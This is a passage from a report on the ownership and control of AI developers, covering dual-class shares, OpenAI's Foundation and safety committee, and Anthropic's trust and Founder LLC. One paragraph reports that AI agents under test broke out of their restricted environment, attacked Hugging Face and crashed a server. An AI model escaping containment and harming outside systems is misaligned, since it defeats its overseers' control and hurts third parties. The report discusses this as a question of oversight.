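SpaceX has also restricted who can put a proposal to a shareholder vote, as Texas law allows listed companies to do. An investor must have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the total, for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since all other shareholders together have less than 18%, nobody can meet the last condition without asking Musk for his support. Under these rules, the investors who forced votes on unequal shares at Alphabet and Meta would have found it much harder to do so.

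The committees don't offer much of a check either. As a controlled company, SpaceX has opted out of having a fully independent committee for pay and nominations. It doesn't count one of the committee's three members, Antonio Gracias, as independent. His investment funds owned 6.7% of the Class A shares.

A merger between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, could change these numbers. Both companies have set up committees of independent directors to consider it. Donald Harrison, an executive at Alphabet, which is SpaceX's second-largest shareholder, left SpaceX's board on 4 November during the merger talks, according to *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election* (Arroyo, 2026). SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company.

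Barclays estimated that Musk would own 37% of a combined SpaceX and Tesla and have 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. The voting estimate looks low. At the market values in the same article, Musk would keep more than 65% of the votes if SpaceX paid for Tesla entirely in one-vote shares and changed nothing else. Barclays must have assumed different terms, and the companies haven't agreed on any. Under either estimate, he would keep his voting majority at SpaceX and gain one at Tesla, where he now has about 20% of the votes.

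### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon give shareholders one vote per share. Both train their own models, but they are more important to AI as investors in other developers and as suppliers of computing power. Microsoft's largest owners are fund managers, chiefly Vanguard and BlackRock, which vote on behalf of millions of savers. Amazon's largest individual owner is Jeff Bezos, its founder and executive chairman. His stake of about 9% gives him considerable influence, but the other shareholders could outvote him.

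The chief executives of these companies can lose their jobs against their will. At Microsoft, for example, the investment firm ValueAct pressed for changes in 2013 while owning less than 1% of the company. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, announced in August that he would retire, and a week later Microsoft agreed to offer ValueAct a seat on the board. ValueAct couldn't have won a board election with its own shares, but it had influence because Microsoft's directors knew the large funds might side with it. At Meta, a campaign like ValueAct's would fail even if every outside shareholder supported it.

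This doesn't make Microsoft or Amazon answerable to the public. Large funds seldom oppose management, so for most purposes the managers are as free from shareholder control as those Berle and Means described. It has also recently become harder to see who casts the votes. In March 2026 Vanguard told the SEC that, after an internal reorganisation, its subsidiaries would report their holdings separately. Alphabet said it no longer knew whether any of them owned more than 5% of its Class A shares.

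Still, if the chief executive of Microsoft or Amazon began doing something reckless with AI, the directors could dismiss that person and expect to keep their own seats. A Meta director who tried to dismiss Zuckerberg would probably be gone soon afterwards. Google's board can dismiss its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has no significant block of votes, but Page and Brin can replace the board.

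### The Chinese developers and Mistral

On paper, founders control some Chinese developers, as Musk controls SpaceX. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded, and Chinese company records in early 2025 showed that he held about 84% of DeepSeek. MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes, but Hong Kong limits such shares more strictly than the United States does. The extra votes end if the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares, and each share has only one vote on some questions, such as appointing independent directors. Zhipu's early investors included funds that belong to several Chinese local governments.

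Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, separates ownership from control without issuing shares that carry extra votes. A group of its senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, can nominate a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Shareholders can change this arrangement only with 95% of the votes cast at a meeting. The partners own little of the company, but in practice no outside investor can take control of the board from them.

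A Chinese founder's votes protect him from other shareholders but not from the state, which has formal powers over all of these companies. Since August 2023, the output of generative AI services offered to the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Companies must allow Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. The state has also taken stakes of about 1%, each with a board seat, in important subsidiaries of some internet companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accepted such an investment in its main Chinese subsidiary in 2021.

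The Chinese state's informal powers over companies are probably greater than its formal ones. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, the authorities halted the listing of Ant, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba paid a record antitrust fine in 2021. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of its votes would fall from more than 50% to about 6%. He gave up a legally sound majority without losing a shareholder vote. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win part of its case, but a Chinese founder in a dispute with the Party leadership has no comparable prospect. Liang's 84% therefore shows that he runs DeepSeek from day to day, but it is a poor guide to who would prevail if Beijing wanted something from the company.

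Mistral, the leading French developer, is private, and its founders still run it. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder.

### What researchers have found about unequal votes

Researchers have studied for decades whether extra votes for founders are good for a company, and almost all of this research measures the effect on investors. *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, is the most careful older study. It lists American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and compares each company's market value with the book value of its assets. Dual-class companies let researchers separate the effect of ownership on a company's value from the effect of votes, which they can't do when ownership and votes go together.

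Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more votes. This is what one would expect if owners look after a company when they have a lot of money in it, and are freer to put their own interests first when nobody can remove them. But founders choose the share structure, and their reasons may also affect the company's value. Gompers and his colleagues tried to correct for this by using characteristics that predict the choice but shouldn't otherwise affect value, such as whether the company bears the founder's name. The estimates were similar but less statistically certain, so the finding suggests but doesn't prove that extra votes lower a company's value.

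The insiders in that study had on average about 40% of the economic rights and 60% of the votes. Page and Brin have a similar share of the votes with about 12% of the equity. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined this wider gap in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019). If a decision cost Meta $1 billion but gave Zuckerberg something personally worth $100 million, such as a flattering acquisition, he would bear $135 million of the cost through his 13.5% stake and be worse off. A controller with 5% would bear $50 million and come out ahead. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that most dual-class companies let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and that a sizeable minority allowed less than 5%.

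In an earlier article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that dual-class structures get worse with age. A founder's vision may be worth protecting when a company is young, but the founder gets older, the market changes, and an heir may take over. The controller also has little reason to give up extra votes, even when the company would be worth more without them, because the other shareholders would receive most of the gain. They proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

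Studies of company age generally support this. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class companies when they listed, but that the advantage faded over the following years. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that companies with permanent extra votes and companies whose extra votes would expire had similar values soon after listing, but that seven or more years later those with permanent extra votes were worth markedly less. These are averages, and individual companies vary a great deal. Google, which listed in 2004, is well past the age at which the average company's advantage disappears, but its shareholders earned about 204% from 2023 to 2025, better than about 93% of S&P 100 companies.

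Recent figures look better for founders. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, tracks American IPOs and how their shares perform afterwards. In 2025, 41% of companies going public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Ritter also found that since 1980, dual-class technology IPOs had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class technology IPOs had trailed by 2.4 points.

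These results don't contradict the older ones, because Ritter's returns cover only three years and the research on age suggests that the costs appear later. They also can't show that extra votes caused the success. Founders of outstanding companies can insist on keeping control more easily than founders of mediocre ones, because investors are eager to buy. A few enormous successes can also pull up the average. The figures do show that, for investors who bought these companies early, having fewer votes did not, on average, come with lower returns.

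None of these studies measured how the companies affected anyone except their shareholders. Other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous release, so a study that found dual-class AI developers to be excellent investments would not show whether they released models too soon.

The argument about small stakes applies to the public too, but a controller's small stake can help or harm them. If holding back a model costs the company $10 billion, a controller with 2% of the equity loses only $200 million, and no shareholder can overrule the decision. That leaves him free to be careful on the public's behalf, or to release the model out of vanity or rivalry. Investors have the same problem in both cases, because he is spending their money on what he wants. The outcome for the public depends on the character of Page, Brin, Zuckerberg or Musk, and eventually of whoever inherits their shares.

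## Does OpenAI's non-profit foundation control the company?

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, legally controls the company that makes ChatGPT. It appoints all of the company's directors, and a committee of its board can stop the company from releasing a model. No founder of OpenAI holds a majority of the votes, unlike at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg does. But there are doubts about how well the non-profit can use its powers in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned to the job five days later.

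### From charity to capped profit

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt non-profit. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders and its directors elected their own successors, so no outsider could buy control or vote the directors out. Musk left the board in 2018.

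Donations proved too small for what the directors wanted to build. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, describes how the board moved the business and all its staff into a new for-profit company in 2019 so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49%. The new company capped what investors and employees could earn at a multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first investors. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

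The investors got a claim on profits but no control. The non-profit's directors ran the company and owed their duties to its mission, and only a minority of them were allowed a financial interest in the company. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". But the company had to keep raising money, and many of its staff held a share of the future profits, so the directors now depended on people who stood to gain from growth.

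### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman that day and removed him from the board. They announced that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest.

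The directors had the legal power to do this, and none of the people who opposed them needed a court to defeat them.

Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. It publicly reaffirmed its support for OpenAI that day and privately pressed the board to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the team could have continued much of the same work.

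By the next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it.

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Thrive was among the investors campaigning for Altman's return, and the sale went ahead after he was back. It's impossible to say how many employees signed the letter out of loyalty, fear for their jobs or interest in the sale, but all three were reasons to support his return. The caps on profit did little to weaken the financial motive, since even a capped share can be worth a great deal to someone about to sell it.

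Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". That director was probably right about the board's duties, because the directors had promised to benefit humanity, not to preserve OpenAI. But if the company had collapsed, most of its staff would have continued the research at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no say.

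On 22 November the board gave in and brought Altman back as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff to win. The directors had given staff and investors almost no explanation, and they hadn't found a permanent successor. But ordinary companies dismiss chief executives without nine-tenths of their staff threatening to leave, and the threat from OpenAI's employees was believable because a rich company with plenty of computing power was ready to hire them all.

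### The inquiry and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI didn't publish the full report.

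That May, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her account differs in emphasis from WilmerHale's but doesn't flatly contradict it, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to any particular product. But the directors relied on Altman for much of what they knew about safety, so they couldn't have supervised safety properly if they didn't believe him.

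In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he wrote for the outside directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. At the trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

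Musk first sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that case in June and filed a similar one in August, by which time he owned a competitor, xAI. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, and the Foundation's powers over the company did not change. The verdict is weak evidence about whether the Foundation controls OpenAI, because the jury was deciding the claims of a co-founder who had become a rival. The testimony is more useful because it included rare accounts of how the non-profit uses its powers.

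### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. The business would have become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the non-profit would have been a large minority shareholder with charitable programmes in health, education and science. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made some of its funding conditional on OpenAI removing the cap.

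The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could object to the restructuring. Jennings had authority because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, and Bonta because it held charitable assets and did its business in California. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The attorneys general set conditions, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

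The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. The Foundation will get an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion.

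In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps. Whether this was a good bargain depends on the size of the extra award and on how much that claim would have yielded, and OpenAI has disclosed neither. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, notes in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the non-profit's ordinary equity before the change was only about 2%. It also objects that the tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public. The Foundation's ordinary stake does this too, since a delay that took $10 billion off OpenAI's value in October 2025 would have reduced the value of that stake by $2.6 billion.

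Later share sales have reduced the Foundation's percentage of the company, but its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The smaller percentage doesn't weaken its control, which comes from a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation would keep a majority of the votes for directors even if it held only one Class N share.

Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove some directors but can't choose any. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation may remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. If votes matched equity in October 2025, Microsoft had 36.5% of the votes outside the Foundation, enough to block any such removal on its own. Fried and Reiter think the removal power is weak, because the Foundation could replace a removed director with a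 similar one.

The company's charter is stricter than the law on public benefit corporations. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, including prices and lobbying, the law's lenient standard applies, and directors balance the mission against those interests. The effect of the stricter rule therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security, and OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation.

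### The safety committee and the two boards

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but the contract isn't public. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

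When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each of them also runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. For now, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors therefore belongs mostly to those same directors.

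### Who can enforce the conditions

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) is a contract that neither side can end alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware set its conditions in a statement of no objection. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises them. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The table lists the main conditions. All but the last apply in both states.

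| Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | The Foundation, through its Class N shares; both attorneys general |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Both attorneys general, chiefly by acting against the Foundation; large shareholders could try to sue |
| The safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; both attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty |
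| The Foundation must approve changes to the mission, mergers, and most new shares that vote on directors | The Foundation; both attorneys general |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation, whose board has the last word on what it needs; both attorneys general |
| A second director, besides Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Both attorneys general |
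| Most of the company's directors are independent | Both attorneys general, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission | Both attorneys general |
| Both headquarters stay in California | California's attorney general |

Members of the public can't enforce any of this. While OpenAI remains unlisted, shareholders need a 2% stake, worth about $10 billion at the recapitalisation, to sue over the balancing.

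Even so, the public has more protection here than at Meta or SpaceX, where no official has a standing right to ask how the controlling shareholder uses his votes. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI's senior managers must be available to California's office every quarter. The Foundation must also pay for the outside experts that office hires to review major changes. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices have the will, the means or the political clout to supervise OpenAI effectively. California's November 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's testing practices suggests that at least one of them has the will. But an attorney general who sues after a bad release can't undo it, and proving that the safety committee neglected its duty requires knowing what the committee was told before the release.

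Two of the conditions required OpenAI to name a second Foundation-only director and publish its first yearly report by late October 2026. As of September, it had not yet done either.

### Is the control only formal?

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, another critic compared OpenAI with California's non-profit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The insurers' charitable assets went to foundations with separate governance, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shares nearly all its directors with the company it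 partly owns.

The Foundation also seems to have few people to supervise the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation had no chief executive, and the members of its safety committee are part-time directors. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the non-profit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer was about research, so it doesn't show that the Foundation has abandoned oversight, but it does suggest that he sees safety as mainly the company's job.

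OpenAI replies that the foundation's legal powers are real. On the day of the recapitalisation, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit "remains in control of the for-profit". Earlier that year, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition from critics in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to.

Better evidence for OpenAI's side came from Kolter, who testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This counters Weissman's claim that the non-profit never imposes anything. But a company that accepts a delay without complaint may not have minded it much, and OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or for how long.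 There is no publicly known case in which the committee stopped something that Altman badly wanted to release.

The committee's role in a serious safety failure in July 2026 is also unclear. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's own account, says that on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The power to halt a release wouldn't have helped, because the harm happened during testing, and the committee would have had to know enough to intervene then.

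### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter, by contrast, think the Foundation's power is real, and worry that its directors could use it badly because nobody with money at stake can dismiss them. They found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where people who chose their own successors could override investors for the sake of a mission.

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let an independent board protect its social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision hurt Unilever's investors, as counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently,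 which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competitors. This part of the comparison is less certain because it assumes that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety. WilmerHale's findings dispute that, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives. The comparison also assumes that the departures made OpenAI less safe, which is plausible but hard to show. Fried also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

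The paper is more persuasive about the long run. Nobody choosing Ben & Jerry's directors in 2000 would have expected their successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and likewise nobody can know who will run the OpenAI Foundation in twenty years. But Fried and Reiter expect little trouble for investors in the near future. OpenAI presumably chose the current directors hoping they would behave differently from the old ones. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation also has more to give away when the company does well. These are reasons to expect the directors to go along with management, and to that extent the paper supports critics who say the Foundation's control is only formal.

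After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the new parent company changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit how long the independent directors could serve, which forced out the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct, and the former directors are challenging the changes in court. OpenAI's investors couldn't easily do the same, because OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to change its bylaws in ways that single out the Foundation's special shares.

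### What could change before a listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026, partly because of safety concerns, and Brockman has since pointed to 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

The Foundation's board could give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. California's memorandum leaves that decision to the board but requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to any amendment that materially reduces the shares' rights. The notice would give the attorney general time to argue in court that the directors were betraying the charity, but not the power to veto the decision. The company must also tell both states in advance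 about significant changes to its governance, such as a cut in the safety committee's authority.

OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to relax the conditions. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so after struggling to list at a reasonable valuation, and said that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Investors who dislike the Foundation's powers would have some leverage then, because OpenAI would want their money.

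OpenAI hasn't made its draft prospectus public, so outsiders don't know whether its founders would get shares with extra votes. A new class of shares that voted on directors would need the Foundation's written approval, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board. Extra votes wouldn't let the founders appoint directors while Class N shares keep their current rights. But unless OpenAI changed the removal rule, founders with two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation could remove up to a third of the company's directors each year, including any who had tried to dismiss Altman.

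## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are traded?

Two small groups control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had four trustees in October 2026, elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold just over half the votes on almost all other shareholder matters. People who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November can't outvote either group. At OpenAI, one non-profit appoints the whole board, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can do so alone. If Anthropic's trustees and founders disagreed, it isn't obvious who would win.

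Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it before the listing. The description below is based on accounts by Lichtenberg, Reuters (in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* and KSL) and Financial Express (*Anthropic IPO*). The Straits Times article covers a draft from September.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and value |
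|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders, other staff and earlier backers | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
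| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

General votes cover matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Only Class A shares trade on Nasdaq. When a partner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares and gain one vote each. The new votes count within the 49.9% that Class A holders share, so a large sale by a partner would reduce every other Class A holder's voting power but not Founder LLC's 50.1%.

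Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the founders' special share, which was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which likened it to the structure at the data company Palantir. Anthropic told investors that its model had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Palantir's founders also have a special class of shares whose votes adjust to keep their total near half, but Palantir, unlike Anthropic, has no trust that elects most of its board.

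### Who decides what

| Decision | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Removing one of the four directors the trust elects | The trust |
| Removing one of the other three directors | The founders, through Founder LLC |
| A merger | The board first, then the founders |
| A shareholder proposal | The founders |
| Replacing the chief executive | A majority of the board |

The listing changed who fills one of the seven board seats. Before it, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the company's charter, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust elected four. Outside investors who held preferred shares controlled the seventh seat, held by Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the new structure, Class A and Class F holders elect all three non-trust directors together, so the founders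 can choose who fills a seat that investors used to control.

An Anthropic merger needs approval from the board and then from the shareholders. The trust elects most of the board and the founders have most of the votes, so either group can block a merger. A buyer could not get around the board by buying up shares on the market, because even someone who owned every Class A share would have 49.9% of the votes and could not be sure of electing a single director.

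Most shareholder proposals at American companies only make a request, so the board can ignore even those that pass. A high vote still embarrasses management, and outside shareholders could use one this way at Anthropic. But they couldn't win unless founders voted with them or disagreed among themselves. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

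The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit pointed out. It would have to act through its four directors, who would be a majority of a full board of seven. But one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and according to loops the trust still hadn't replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, so a motion to dismiss Amodei would have failed on a tie. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would first have to fill the empty seat with someone who agreed with them. Even if dismissed, Amodei would stay on the board unless the founders voted him off.

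The board also has a safety and risk committee. The trust chose both of its members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee can stop a release, but KSL mentions no such power for Anthropic's.

### How seven founders cast one vote

Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, however many ordinary shares they own. A majority decides, so four founders voting together can settle nearly any question put to shareholders, including the election of three directors. Dario Amodei has no more say in these decisions than any of the other six. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they please.

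If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favor a merger, so does 60% of the Class F share's 50.1% of the total vote, and the merger gets 60% overall. The Class A holders therefore decide the outcome as though the Class F share didn't exist. Seven founders voting yes or no can deadlock only if someone abstains, but six or four can split evenly.

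A founder leaves the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or losing membership for "cause". As members leave, fewer people are needed for a majority:

| Founders in the LLC | Founders needed to direct 50.1% of the votes | Can yes and no votes tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No |

The arrangement ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, two people could direct more than half of the votes. If the last three founders included both Amodeis, the siblings could direct those votes together.

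Lichtenberg counts only founders toward the minimum of three, but the Reuters article on the September draft refers to founders "or their successors". Counting successors could extend the founders' control by decades. If the founders can also choose their successors, people who had nothing to do with starting Anthropic could inherit its most powerful share, as Musk's heirs could at SpaceX.

When Class F lapses, ordinary (Class A) shareholders will have a majority in elections for only the three seats that the trust doesn't fill. According to KSL, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a seat may not come up for election for up to three years. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will keep choosing the other four directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who covers AI safety, concludes that the founders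 will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it afterwards.

### The founders' equity, votes and giving pledge

According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and kept between 237 million and 241 million, including a small number of options and unissued stock awards. Together they hold 1.673 billion shares. Each founder's holding is 3.2% of Class A, so there must be about 7.5 billion Class A shares. All of Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the $83 offering price, so there were roughly 13.3 billion shares across the classes with economic rights.

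Buyers in the offering got about 980 million Class A shares, which is 7.4% of the company's 13.3 billion shares and 13.1% of the 7.5 billion Class A shares. Class A has 49.9% of the general votes, so the buyers have 13.1% × 49.9%, or 6.5%, of those votes. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Holder | Shares | Share of the equity | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC (Class F) | 1 | 0% | 50.1% |
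| The seven founders' own Class A shares | 1.67 billion | 13% | 11% |
| Buyers in the offering | 0.98 billion | 7% | 6.5% |
| Other Class A holders | 4.9 billion | 37% | 32% |
| Class N holders | 5.8 billion | 43% | 0% |

The last two rows were calculated by subtraction, so they are less exact than the others. If the partners sold all their Class N shares to unrelated buyers, the number of Class A shares would rise to about 13.3 billion. Investors who bought in the offering would still own 7.4% of Anthropic, but their share of the votes would fall from 6.5% to 3.7%.

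The founders together have about 13% of the equity and 61% of the votes, almost exactly Zuckerberg's position at Meta. But they would keep much more of their voting power than he would if they gave away most of their shares. All seven have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes, and that 80% is worth about $111 billion at the offering price. If they gave it away, they would own about 2.5% of the company. Their ordinary votes would drop from 11% of the total to a little over 2%, but with Class F they would still have about 52% of all votes. If Zuckerberg gave away 80% of his shares and those became one-vote shares, he would have about 22% of Meta's votes.

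The founders might not lose much voting power by donating shares. Dario Amodei already has irrevocable permission to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity and let the donor recommend where it goes. If all the founders gave shares to such funds and kept the right to vote them, they would still have about 61% of the votes.

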